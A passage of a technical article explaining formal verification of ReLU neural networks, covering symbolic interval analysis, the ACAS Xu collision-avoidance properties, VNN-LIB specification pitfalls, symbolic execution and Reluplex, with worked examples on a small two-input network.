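# Certifying neural networks with symbolic interval analysis, and what the certificates leave out

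## Networks, input ranges and what a certificate states

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that tries to prove facts about a trained network's outputs, whereas ordinary testing only samples them. Symbolic interval analysis is a verification method that proves a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated range. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) introduced it at Columbia University in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, as part of a program called ReluVal, and later verifiers have kept its main ideas. The field now has a yearly contest. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers run every tool on the same hardware, with the networks in one standard file format and the properties to prove in another.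 A certificate is a verifier's verdict that a property holds.

### Networks built from ReLUs

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. In a feedforward network the numbers pass through a sequence of layers and never loop back. Each layer consists of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies every number from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more constant, the bias. The total is the neuron's weighted sum, z. The neuron then applies an activation function to z, and in a ReLU network (the name is short for "rectified linear unit") that function is

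ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

ReLU leaves a positive weighted sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. A whole layer computes v′ = ReLU(Wv + b), where v holds the values from the previous layer, W the weights and b the biases. The last layer usually omits the ReLU so that outputs can be negative.

Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, so the network is a function f that always gives the same output for the same input. Without the ReLUs, the layers would combine into a single linear expression, and its largest value over a range could be found by checking the ends of the range. The ReLUs put bends in the function. It is still linear between the bends, but a network with many neurons can have a huge number of linear pieces.

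A very small network is enough to show most of what a verifier has to deal with. It has two inputs, x and y, two ReLU neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(2x + 3y)

h2 = ReLU(x + y − 8)

f = h1 − h2

The input x may take any value in [4, 6] and y any value in [1, 5]. At x = 5 and y = 4, the two weighted sums are 22 and 1. Both are positive, so f = 22 − 1 = 21. At x = 4 and y = 1, the sums are 11 and −3, so the second ReLU outputs 0 and f = 11.

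The network adapts an example that Wang and colleagues used to explain ReluVal. Their second neuron computes ReLU(x + y), without the −8. Both of their weighted sums are positive over the whole range, so neither ReLU changes its input and the output is x + 2y. Subtracting 8 makes the second neuron active for some inputs in the range and inactive for others, and such neurons cause most of the difficulty in larger networks.

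### Adversarial inputs

Interest in proofs comes largely from a discovery about image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found such a change for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. The altered images, which they named "adversarial examples", were hard to tell from the originals by eye. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, stressed that networks often give these wrong answers with high confidence. The definition has changed little since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, well-crafted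 change and makes the network give a wrong output.

Random testing is a poor guide here, as a comparison in the 2013 paper shows. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made the network misclassify every training image. Larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors on the same network. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of the input space that random sampling around an image rarely hits.

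A directed search does better than random sampling, but its failure to find a violation is still weak evidence that none exists. Wang and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on 40 cases from an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which a violation did exist. The attack starts from a seed input and follows the network's gradient (the direction in which the output changes fastest) towards a violation. It found violations in 6 of the 40 cases with 10 random seeds and in 24 with 50 seeds, which still left 16 undetected.

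Research on defences has a similar history. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, observes that researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against fairly weak attacks, only for stronger attacks to break them. It cites one study that bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial inputs and another that bypassed 13 defences.

A tester also cannot try every input. A grid of 1,000 values for each of five inputs has 10¹⁵ points, and the network could still give a wrong output between two of them.

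### The statement and the possible verdicts

A certificate replaces the search with a universal statement. In the form that Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, use for the whole field, it reads:

for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

X is a region of inputs, Y is a set of acceptable outputs, and f is the network with its weights fixed. The lowercase x stands for the full list of inputs. In ReluVal, X is an input box, meaning that each input feature has its own interval and may take any value in it, regardless of the other features' values. The statement covers every point in X, so a single point whose output is outside Y makes it false, however unlikely that point is in practice. It also applies only to this f, so a developer who retrains the network needs a new certificate.

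A certificate makes a much narrower claim than "the network is correct". Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that for most tasks given to neural networks, nobody can write down what correct would mean. There is no mathematical definition of recognising a cat, for example, which is a large part of why people train networks for such tasks. People can often state some condition that a good network ought to meet, such as never steering a robot to the right when there is an obstacle on its right, and a certificate covers only the conditions they have stated.

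If the statement is false, X contains a counterexample, an input whose output falls outside Y. In a small example from Albarghouthi, the function is r = x + 1, the region is all x up to 0.1, and the property is that r is at most 1. Setting x to 0.1 gives r = 1.1, so the property fails. Apart from questions of rounding, anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. There is no comparably easy way to check that the statement is true, because it covers infinitely many inputs.

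A verifier reports that the property holds, reports a violation (ideally with a counterexample), or returns "unknown". An "unknown" result usually comes from approximation. Finding the exact set of outputs that a network can produce from X takes a lot of computation, so many verifiers compute a larger set that certainly contains it. Suppose the limit on an output is 25 and the verifier can show only that the output never exceeds 30. The true maximum might be 24, which is within the limit, or 29, which is not, and the calculation cannot determine which. A verifier can also fail to reach an answer because it runs out of time. ReluVal reports a timeout when it reaches a preset number of rounds without an answer.

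Two words describe how far to trust a verifier:

- A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved.
- A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property.

Neither soundness nor completeness is very useful alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "holds" is complete. Safety requires soundness, because an unsound verifier can certify a dangerous network, while an incomplete one only fails to certify some good ones. All the methods that Liu and colleagues survey are sound in their mathematical form, and several give up completeness for speed. The survey's formal definition of completeness is somewhat stricter than the one above. It requires that a verifier never answer "unknown" and report a violation only where one exists.

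### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes in the positions and speeds of the aircraft it protects (the "ownship") and of a nearby intruder, and issues one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

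The designers first stored the decision logic as a numeric table with a score for each advisory in each situation. According to Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, even a reduced version of the table held 600 million numbers and took over 2 GB, too much for certified avionics hardware. They estimated that a representation under 120 MB would be small enough. To shrink the table, they trained neural networks to approximate the scores.

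Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, an earlier verifier, took an array of 45 such networks as their case study, and ReluVal's developers used the same array. Seven quantities describe an encounter. Five of them are the inputs to each network:

- the distance to the intruder
- the angle to the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading
- the intruder's own heading relative to the ownship's
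- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed

The other two quantities, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network to use. The previous advisory has five possible values, and the designers reduced the time to nine values, so there are 45 networks. Each has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and five outputs, one score per advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. (With the networks in the 2018 paper by Julian and colleagues, it chooses the highest.) Each network has 13,305 weights and biases, and all 45 together need less than 3 MB.

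These networks are tiny by current standards, yet testing could not establish how they behave. Katz and colleagues mention that earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which they judged insufficient to show that a continuous function has no faults.

A proof about the ACAS Xu neural networks does not necessarily apply to the operational system. Wang and colleagues describe ACAS Xu as a system that uses neural networks, but the 45 networks were an early prototype. The operational logic is in certified lookup tables, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026). Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables, point by point. The networks agreed with the table on 92% to 99% of states where its advisory was clear of conflict, but on only 57% to 70% of states where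 it called for a turn.

Those last figures are strikingly low compared with the 90% to 94% agreement on turns that Julian and colleagues reported for a network of their own. The two groups used different tables. The 2026 comparison covered nearly 90 million states for each previous advisory, while the 2018 one covered 120 million in total, so some of the gap may come from the tables rather than the networks. Either way, proving a property of a network does not prove it of the table, and a network can satisfy a property while disagreeing with the table in many situations.

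### What the attacker may do

ReluVal's developers framed their work as security analysis and assumed an attacker who can set the network's inputs to any values within the ranges the property specifies, but can do nothing else. In their example, an intruder aircraft can fly at any speed from 0 to 500 miles per hour. If the network wrongly advises a right turn for some angle of approach, an attacker who knows this can fly in at that angle and cause a collision.

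In some respects this attacker is very strong. The certificate covers every point in the box, so it holds whether or not the attacker has studied the weights, and however long or cleverly he searches. The box may also contain input combinations that no real intruder could produce, since an intruder does not control the ownship's speed. Each feature can also have its own range, whereas work on images usually puts a single bound on the overall size of the change.

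The attacker is weak in other respects. NIST lists six capabilities that attackers on predictive AI systems may have, including control over the training data, the model's parameters and the source code. ReluVal's attacker controls the inputs at the time of use, and the proof takes the weights as given. This report uses "input-driven vulnerability" to mean a harmful output that an attacker can cause just by choosing the network's input. A sound certificate rules out input-driven vulnerabilities within X that would break the stated property. It does not cover attacks on the sensors or on the computer that runs the network.

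The small network can stand in for an aircraft controller. In the illustration by Wang and colleagues, x is the distance to the intruder, y is its angle of approach, and the output is a steering angle that must not exceed 20. The adapted network uses a limit of 25 instead. X is the box with x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], Y is the set of all numbers up to 25, and the question is whether f can exceed 25 anywhere in the box. The value of 21 at (5, 4) shows only that f stays within the limit at that point.

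## Writing the property to be checked

The requirement on the small network, f ≤ 25, was an inequality from the start. Requirements for real systems usually begin as sentences, such as "turn hard right if an aircraft is close on the left". Someone has to translate the sentence into an input region X and an output condition Y before a verifier can work on it. The verifier then proves the inequalities, but a person has to judge whether they match the sentence.

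### Two ACAS Xu properties

Reluplex's developers wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks, φ1 to φ10, which the yearly competition still uses. Property φ1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. As Wang and colleagues restate it, the score must not exceed 1,500 when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away (about 10.6 miles) and flies at 60 feet per second or less (about 41 mph), and the ownship flies at 1,145 feet per second or more (about 780 mph).

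A box needs a lower and an upper bound for each of the network's five inputs, and those three limits supply only some of these. The missing bounds come from the full range of each input, which MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* lists. The table shows the resulting box for φ1 beside the box for φ5, which concerns a nearby intruder.

| Input | Full range | φ1 | φ5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (feet) | 0 to 60,760 | 55,947.691 to 60,760 | 250 to 400 |
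| Angle to intruder (radians) | −π to π | −π to π | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Intruder's relative heading (radians) | −π to π | −π to π | −π to −π + 0.005 |
| Ownship speed (feet per second) | 100 to 1,200 | 1,145 to 1,200 | 100 to 400 |
| Intruder speed (feet per second) | 0 to 1,200 | 0 to 60 | 0 to 400 |

Let y0 be the score for clear of conflict, y1 for weak left, y2 for weak right, y3 for strong left and y4 for strong right. The output condition of φ1 is y0 ≤ 1500, which must hold throughout the box for each of the 45 networks.

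φ1 is weaker than it may sound. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score, so φ1 only limits how unfavourable the score for clear of conflict can be. A network that gave clear of conflict 1,400 and strong left 3 would satisfy φ1 while ordering a hard turn because of a slow aircraft ten miles away. Wang and colleagues' own φ12 uses the same box and does require clear of conflict to have the lowest score, but they checked it on only one network.

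φ5 requires the network to advise "strong right" when the intruder is near and approaching from the left. It applies to one network, the one for a previous advisory of clear of conflict and no time left before vertical separation is lost. Angles run anticlockwise, so 0.2 to 0.4 radians means 11 to 23 degrees to the left of the ownship's nose. A relative heading close to −π means that the intruder is flying in almost exactly the opposite direction.

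"Strong right has the lowest score" compares five outputs, so it becomes four inequalities that must all hold:

y4 < y0, y4 < y1, y4 < y2 and y4 < y3.

A verifier does best to bound each difference, such as y0 − y4, and show that it is always positive, because bounding the two scores separately can fail to prove a property that holds. For example, if y4 ranges from 1 to 3 and y0 from 2 to 4, the ranges overlap, but y0 may be exactly 1 higher than y4 at every input. The strict inequality also matters, because with ≤ a tie would satisfy the property, and the advisory would then depend on how the surrounding software breaks ties.

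φ3 covers an intruder directly ahead and closing, and requires only that clear of conflict is *not* the lowest score, so the condition is y1 < y0 or y2 < y0 or y3 < y0 or y4 < y0. Advising any turn satisfies it, even a turn in the wrong direction. In φ6 the intruder may be on either side but not ahead, so the verifier has to prove the property for two separate boxes.

### Regions around one example

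Setting a separate range for each input works well when each input means something by itself, as a speed does. It is of little use for images, because nobody can write down the ranges of pixel values that make up a handwritten 7, so people write properties for image classifiers by starting from a real image and allowing small changes to it.

The usual property of this kind is local robustness. In the definition given by Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, a network is locally robust at a reference input if every input within a distance ε of it gets the same label as the reference. If the label is 7, the score for 7 must stay above each of the other nine scores. The meaning of ε depends on how the distance is measured:

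- L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel.
- L1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.
- L2 distance is the square root of the sum of their squares.

An L∞ region is a box in which each pixel can vary by up to ε, so interval methods can use it directly as input. For the same ε, the L1 region lies inside the L2 region, which lies inside the L∞ box. A proof for L∞ therefore covers the other two, as Wang and colleagues point out.

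The reverse does not hold. In a digit image of 784 pixels, changing every pixel by 1 gives an L∞ distance of 1, an L2 distance of 28 and an L1 distance of 784, so a counterexample from the L∞ box may lie far outside the L1 region of the same ε. Neurify, a second verifier from the same research group, deals with this by adding the L1 or L2 limit as an extra constraint and passing it to a solver (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018, *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*).

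A local robustness proof covers only the images inside the chosen regions. ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 randomly chosen digit images safe against a change of 1 in every pixel value, and 721 safe against a change of 2. Each of the 956 proofs in the first result covers the box around one image, and none applies to the next image someone writes. About 96% of similar images would probably also pass, but that is a statistical estimate, and it fails if the new images come from a different source.

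Local robustness does not guarantee that the label is correct. If the network classifies an image of a 7 as a 1, a certificate for that image guarantees the same mistake throughout the box. The box also excludes many harmless changes. Sliding a digit one pixel sideways can turn white pixels black, which is far beyond any small ε, although a person would hardly notice.

Some properties describe a specific kind of change instead. A change in brightness adds the same amount to every pixel, and a change in contrast multiplies every pixel by the same factor. Each has a single adjustable number, so the region is a line through the input space, however many pixels there are. Neurify's developers tried both on a self-driving network with 30,000 inputs, using 10 random images. The property required the steering angle to stay within 30 degrees of its original value.

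When each pixel could change independently by up to 1, Neurify proved the property for 5 of the 10 images. When the limit was 10, it found violations in all 10. For brightness changes of up to 10, it proved the property for all 10 images. These results are consistent because uniform brightness changes are a tiny part of what an L∞ box allows. The brightness certificate covers a scene that dims evenly, but not a shadow across half the road or a combined change in brightness and contrast. The 30-degree tolerance is also very loose, since a network that steered the car 29 degrees off course would pass. Researchers have also written input regions for stickers and small camera movements.

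Domain knowledge can also define a region in less geometric terms. For Drebin, a dataset for training Android malware detectors, Wang and colleagues required the network to keep labelling a malicious app as malware when an attacker adds permissions without changing what the app does. A malware author can easily add permissions, but the property doesn't cover an author who rewrites the code.

### Properties that compare two runs

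In local robustness one of the two inputs is fixed. Some requirements relate two inputs that can both vary.

Monotonicity is one example. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes networks that estimate how many rows a database query will return. The property requires f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′, because a query that covers a wider range should never get a smaller estimate. A network can satisfy this inequality and still give badly wrong estimates, for example by always outputting zero. Some monotonicity properties are only local. A Collins Aerospace benchmark for networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts checks shifts of 5% to 20% from selected test points.

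Global robustness applies the idea of small changes to a whole region. In the definition that Fukuda and colleagues use, a network is (ε, δ)-globally robust for one of its outputs if

for all x and x′ in X, |x − x′|∞ ≤ ε implies |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ.

The small network from the previous section provides an example of such a proof. If x and y each change by at most 0.1, then 2x + 3y changes by at most 0.5 and x + y − 8 changes by at most 0.2. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so f changes by at most 0.7, and the network is (0.1, 0.7)-globally robust.

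The definition limits the change in a score because a global rule that nearby inputs must share a label would fail for any classifier that assigns two labels within a connected region. Such a classifier must switch labels somewhere, and inputs on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close together. Fukuda and colleagues give adaptive cruise control as a case where the property is useful, since similar surroundings should not lead to drastically different control actions. Unlike 1,000 local certificates, a global certificate covers the next input, provided it lies in X. It does not establish that the output is correct, since a network with a constant output passes for any δ. It is also harder to prove, because the verifier has to reason about two copies of the network together.

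### Describing the violation

Verifiers read properties in a language called VNN-LIB, and a VNN-LIB query describes the violation instead of the property. After a line giving the version number, the query for the small network looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 4.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 6.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 5.0))
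(assert (> Y[0] 25.0))
```

The first four assertions define the input box, and the last one negates f ≤ 25. The solver looks for an input that makes every assertion true. If it finds one, the query is "satisfiable" and the input is a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, the query is "unsatisfiable" and the property is proved.

Negation also swaps "and" with "or". φ5 holds if y4 is below all four other scores, so it fails if y0 ≤ y4 or y1 ≤ y4 or y2 ≤ y4 or y3 ≤ y4. A robustness query has the same form, with one alternative for each wrong label.

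*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 1.0 of the language had no formal grammar, so solvers came to accept incompatible variants. Version 1.0 also had no precise account of what a query meant and no way to state which kind of numbers the solver should use. It assumed one network with one input and one output, so anyone comparing two runs had to merge two copies into a single file, which meant the verified file was not the deployed one. Networks were altered for other reasons too. In one aircraft-taxiing benchmark, the proposers added a connection that copied the inputs to the output because their property depended on both.

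Daggitt (2025) announced the new version of the standard on 14 December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and a mathematical definition of what each query means. A query can now involve several networks, several inputs and outputs per network, and values in the hidden layers. An "equal-to" declaration marks two networks as the same file, as monotonicity and global robustness require, and lets the solver reuse bounds from one copy on the other. An "isomorphic-to" declaration serves a similar purpose for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

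The word "real" in the example is also new. It lets the solver treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although the deployed network rounds its numbers, and Roy and colleagues warn that the result may then be unsound. No arithmetic operations have been added. Trigonometric functions are still missing, so those needed for a power-grid benchmark had to be built into the network.

### How specifications go wrong

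A query written in a precise language can still be wrong. The simplest mistake is to write the wanted condition where the violation belongs. If the last line above were `(<= Y[0] 25.0)`, the solver could return the point (5, 4), where f is 21, and an acceptable output would look like a violation. Contradictory input limits are more dangerous because they make every property count as proved. If the query required X[0] to be at least 6 and at most 4, no input would qualify, and the answer would be "unsatisfiable" whatever the network did. Deleting the output line and rerunning the query catches this mistake, since the answer should then be "satisfiable" if the limits are consistent.

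Units also cause problems, because developers usually rescale inputs before training. An engineer may think of the inputs in feet and radians, but the network receives small numbers around zero. Two versions of the ACAS Xu networks exist, and MathWorks notes that the competition's version needs its inputs and outputs shifted and rescaled. The documentation for CAISAR, a verification platform hosted by Frama-C, also adapts the limits in φ1 before checking it.

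If the scaling subtracts the midpoint of each range and divides by its width, an ownship speed of 1,145 feet per second becomes 0.45. Entered unscaled, 1,145 corresponds to a speed of about 1.26 million feet per second, and the certificate applies to aircraft that cannot exist. An unscaled output limit can make a property trivial. If the scores are in single digits, almost any network will satisfy a limit of 1,500. The language Vehicle reduces the risk of such errors by letting authors write a property in the units of the problem and include the conversion in the specification.

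The sign convention for scores also varies. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* states φ1 as requiring that the clear-of-conflict score not fall below −1500. This is the same requirement when the advisory with the highest score is selected, but it would be wrong for networks that use the lowest score instead.

The appendix to the ReluVal paper appears to misstate φ9, which requires "strong left" for a nearby intruder. In the original property, the intruder is 8 to 23 degrees to the right. The appendix prints an angle of 0.7 to 3.141592 radians, which puts the intruder on the left, anywhere from 40 degrees off the nose to directly behind. The same range appears in φ10, the next property in the list, so this looks like a copying error. The experiment may well have used the original range, but anyone who used the printed one would be checking a different and rather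 strange requirement.

A range can also be typed correctly and still leave out states that the system will meet. In φ5, the property for a near intruder approaching from the left, the range of headings is only 0.3 degrees wide. An intruder one degree off the opposite course is outside the box. So is one with a relative heading of +3.141 radians, although that is almost the same direction as −3.141, which is inside. In φ14, Wang and colleagues check the same box on the networks for a previous strong left or strong right, but none of their 15 properties covers it for a previous weak turn.

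Sometimes the property is too strict. φ2 requires that clear of conflict never has the *worst* score when the intruder is distant and slow, and Reluplex reported violations in nearly all of the 36 networks that φ2 covers. The developers later decided this was acceptable. The networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advisory, so a turn already under way can continue even when the intruder is far off. When a counterexample shows that the requirement is too strict, engineers may reasonably change the requirement instead of the network.

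Text is harder to specify because a sentence has no natural input box. The safeNLP benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, uses a language model to turn each sentence into an embedding, a list of 30 numbers that a small classifier then labels. One of its two classifiers deals with users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other with medical questions to chatbots. The benchmark's creators generated rewordings of each sentence by altering characters, replacing words and having another language model paraphrase it. They then took the smallest box containing all the resulting embeddings. Each of the 1,080 specifications requires the classifier to give every point in one such box the positive label.

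Such a box represents a meaning poorly. It has 2³⁰ corners, more than a billion, and almost none of its points are embeddings of sentences. A counterexample may therefore be a list of numbers that no user could produce by typing. The box may also contain a sentence with a different meaning that belongs in the negative class, in which case a certificate guarantees that the classifier gets that sentence wrong. A new paraphrase of the original question may also fall just outside the box.

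*NLP Verification* (2024), which sets out the method behind the benchmark, calls the mismatch between sentences and regions of numbers the "embedding gap". It proposes generating further rewordings and measuring how many fall inside the verified boxes. A larger box would contain more rewordings, but it would also make the property harder to prove and contain more sentences that mean something else.

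## Exact checking by symbolic execution

The box contains infinitely many inputs, but we can check whether f exceeds 25 on any of them by splitting the problem into a few cases in which the network is linear and the answer is easy to compute. This method, called symbolic execution, comes from software analysis, where researchers have used it since the 1970s to work out what a program does on whole groups of inputs at once.

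### Running a program on symbols

An ordinary test runs a program on one particular value. Symbolic execution runs it on a symbol that stands for any value. Suppose an airline charges 5 euros for a bag, plus 2 euros for every kilogram over 20:

```
if w > 20:
    fee = 5 + 2*(w - 20)
else:
    fee = 5
```

When the weight w is left as a symbol, w > 20 could be true or false, so symbolic execution follows both branches. It records the condition w > 20 and the result 2w − 35 on one branch, and the condition w ≤ 20 and the result 5 on the other. The conditions recorded along a path make up its path condition.

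To check whether a bag of up to 30 kg can cost more than 25 euros, a constraint solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas) looks for a weight w with 20 < w ≤ 30 and 2w − 35 > 25. No such weight exists, because the last inequality requires w > 30. The other path always gives a price of 5 euros, so the two checks together rule out a price above 25 euros for every weight up to 30 kg.

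*Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) translates neural networks into ordinary programs by treating each ReLU as an if-statement that returns the neuron's weighted sum z if z > 0 and returns 0 otherwise. A path through such a program corresponds to an activation pattern, which is a list of which neurons are on (outputting z) and which are off (outputting 0).

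The network is linear within a single activation pattern. Each weighted sum in the first layer is a linear expression in the inputs. A neuron that is on outputs its expression unchanged and a neuron that is off outputs 0, so the sums in the next layer are linear too, and so on up to the output. The path condition consists of one linear inequality per neuron, so the inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) counts a neuron whose weighted sum is exactly 0 as both on and off, so neighbouring regions share their boundary and no input falls between them.

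### The exact range of the small network

The small network computes f = h1 − h2, with h1 = ReLU(2x + 3y) and h2 = ReLU(x + y − 8), for x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]. The sum 2x + 3y is at least 11 in this box, so h1 is always on. The sum x + y − 8 runs from −3 to 3, so h2 may be on or off. A neuron like h2, which the computed bounds leave undecided, is called unstable. Two of the four conceivable patterns remain:

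- On path A, h2 is on. The path condition is x + y ≥ 8, and f = (2x + 3y) − (x + y − 8) = x + 2y + 8.
- On path B, h2 is off. The path condition is x + y ≤ 8, and f = 2x + 3y.

A linear function on a flat-sided region takes its largest and smallest values at corners, and here each region has only four.

| Path | Corners (x, y) | f at those corners | Range of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 2), (4, 4), (4, 5), (6, 5) | 18, 20, 22, 24 | [18, 24] |
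| B | (4, 1), (6, 1), (6, 2), (4, 4) | 11, 15, 18, 20 | [11, 20] |

The true range of f over the box is therefore [11, 24], so the property f ≤ 25 holds. A limit of 23 would fail, with (6, 5) as a counterexample.

This result depends on the path conditions. The point (6, 5) is not on path B, because 6 + 5 is more than 8, so the value of 27 that path B's formula, 2x + 3y, gives there is not a violation. In larger networks the regions have far too many corners to list, and a linear programming solver finds the largest value without checking every corner.

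### The number of patterns

Each unstable neuron can be on or off, so n of them allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. *Neural Network Verification with DSE* (dynamic symbolic execution), by Böing, Howar and colleagues, reports that listing all the patterns first and then checking their path conditions was infeasible even for a network with 19 ReLUs, which has 524,288 conceivable patterns. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and if all were unstable there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

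Many of these patterns can never occur. If one neuron computes ReLU(x) and another ReLU(−x), no value of x turns both on. Having few inputs also limits how many patterns are possible. With two inputs, each first-layer neuron switches on or off along a straight line, and 19 lines cut the plane into at most 191 pieces. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, the 50 neurons of the first layer allow at most 2.4 million feasible patterns out of 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵). That is still a lot for one layer, and the next five layers can divide each piece further.

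To benefit from this, a program has to detect impossible patterns early. Böing and colleagues checked the path conditions after each layer. If the conditions so far contradict each other, every path that starts the same way is impossible, and the program can drop them all at once. On a network with 38 ReLUs, listing the feasible paths took 15 hours, and checking a property on them took about five and a half minutes. The general-purpose solvers MathSAT and Z3, each given the whole problem in one piece, took 43 minutes and more than five days, respectively.

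The list of paths took 15 hours to build, but it can be reused to check other properties of the same network. If each property took about as long as this one, the method's total time would fall below MathSAT's at around the 24th property. However, this network is very small, with only 38 ReLUs.

### Why no shortcut works for every network

Katz and colleagues, who developed Reluplex, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, such as those describing a violation. This means that the problem is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Being in NP means, roughly, that a "yes" answer comes with evidence that is quick to check, in this case a counterexample.

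For the second part, Katz and colleagues turned a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle supplies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause has at least one true term. In the network, each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not c" becomes 1 − c. A clause with terms q1, q2 and q3 becomes

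1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The output adds up the clauses. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the output equal the number of clauses, so a fast verifier for all networks would also be a fast solver for all such puzzles.

The original proof has a gap at this point. A network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, and Katz and colleagues tried to restrict them to values near 0 or 1 by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a small number ε. But x = 0.5 gives 0, which is allowed. Requiring ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) to equal 0.5 works, because only 0 and 1 satisfy it. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs flaws in both parts of the proof, so the theorem stands. It also shows that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer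 and one output.

The theorem is about the worst case. No known algorithm is fast on every network, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. But trained networks aren't constructed to encode logic problems, and a method can be much faster on them than the worst case suggests.

### How Reluplex postpones the cases

Reluplex is also exact, but it splits a ReLU into its two cases only after trying to proceed without the split. The name combines ReLU with simplex, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities.

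Reluplex uses two variables for each ReLU, one for the weighted sum and one for the output, and at first it allows the output to differ from the ReLU of the sum. The simplex steps look for values that satisfy all the linear conditions. Reluplex then picks a ReLU whose two values do not match, changes one to fit the other, and runs more simplex steps to repair any linear condition this broke. In the experiments by Katz and colleagues, Reluplex split a ReLU into cases only after correcting it five times.

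Suppose we want to know whether f can be 22 or more on the small network. Simplex might first arrive at x = 4 and y = 5, with h2 = 0 and f = 23. This satisfies the linear conditions but violates the ReLU condition, because the weighted sum is 4 + 5 − 8 = 1, so h2 should also be 1. Correcting h2 lowers f to 22, which still meets the threshold, so Reluplex has found a valid input without splitting the ReLU into cases.

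Now suppose we ask whether f can exceed 25. Simplex can return x = 6 and y = 5 with h2 = 0, which gives f = 27. Correcting h2 to 3 lowers f to 24, which is too low. No other correction can succeed, because no input gives f above 25, so Reluplex eventually has to split on h2. With h2 on, f cannot exceed 24, and with h2 off, it cannot exceed 20. Neither case allows f to exceed 25, so the property is proved. These are the same two cases as paths A and B, so Reluplex has not reduced the number of cases here.

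The savings come in larger networks, where most ReLUs never need a split. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, but the deepest chain of nested splits averaged between 21 and 69, depending on the property. One reason is that fixing a single neuron narrows the possible values of others, which may then be always on or always off. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the rest.

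The Reluplex paper also compares the solver with existing tools on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex solved all eight, the optimiser Gurobi solved three, and Z3 solved none. Gurobi was quick whenever it could avoid splitting into cases and ran out of time whenever it could not, which suggests that the case splits were the obstacle. Reluplex is slow by later standards, and one of its ACAS Xu proofs took about two days.

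*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends this approach to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) has the verifier Marabou store the combinations of on and off neurons it has found to be impossible. A combination that is impossible in one box is impossible in every smaller box inside it, so Marabou can skip it in later queries about the same network. This made verification up to 1.9 times faster but did not improve the worst case.

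### Testing selected paths

Symbolic execution proves a property only if the solver rules out a violation on every feasible path. Many tools apply the same method to a few chosen paths to look for failures, which takes much less computation.

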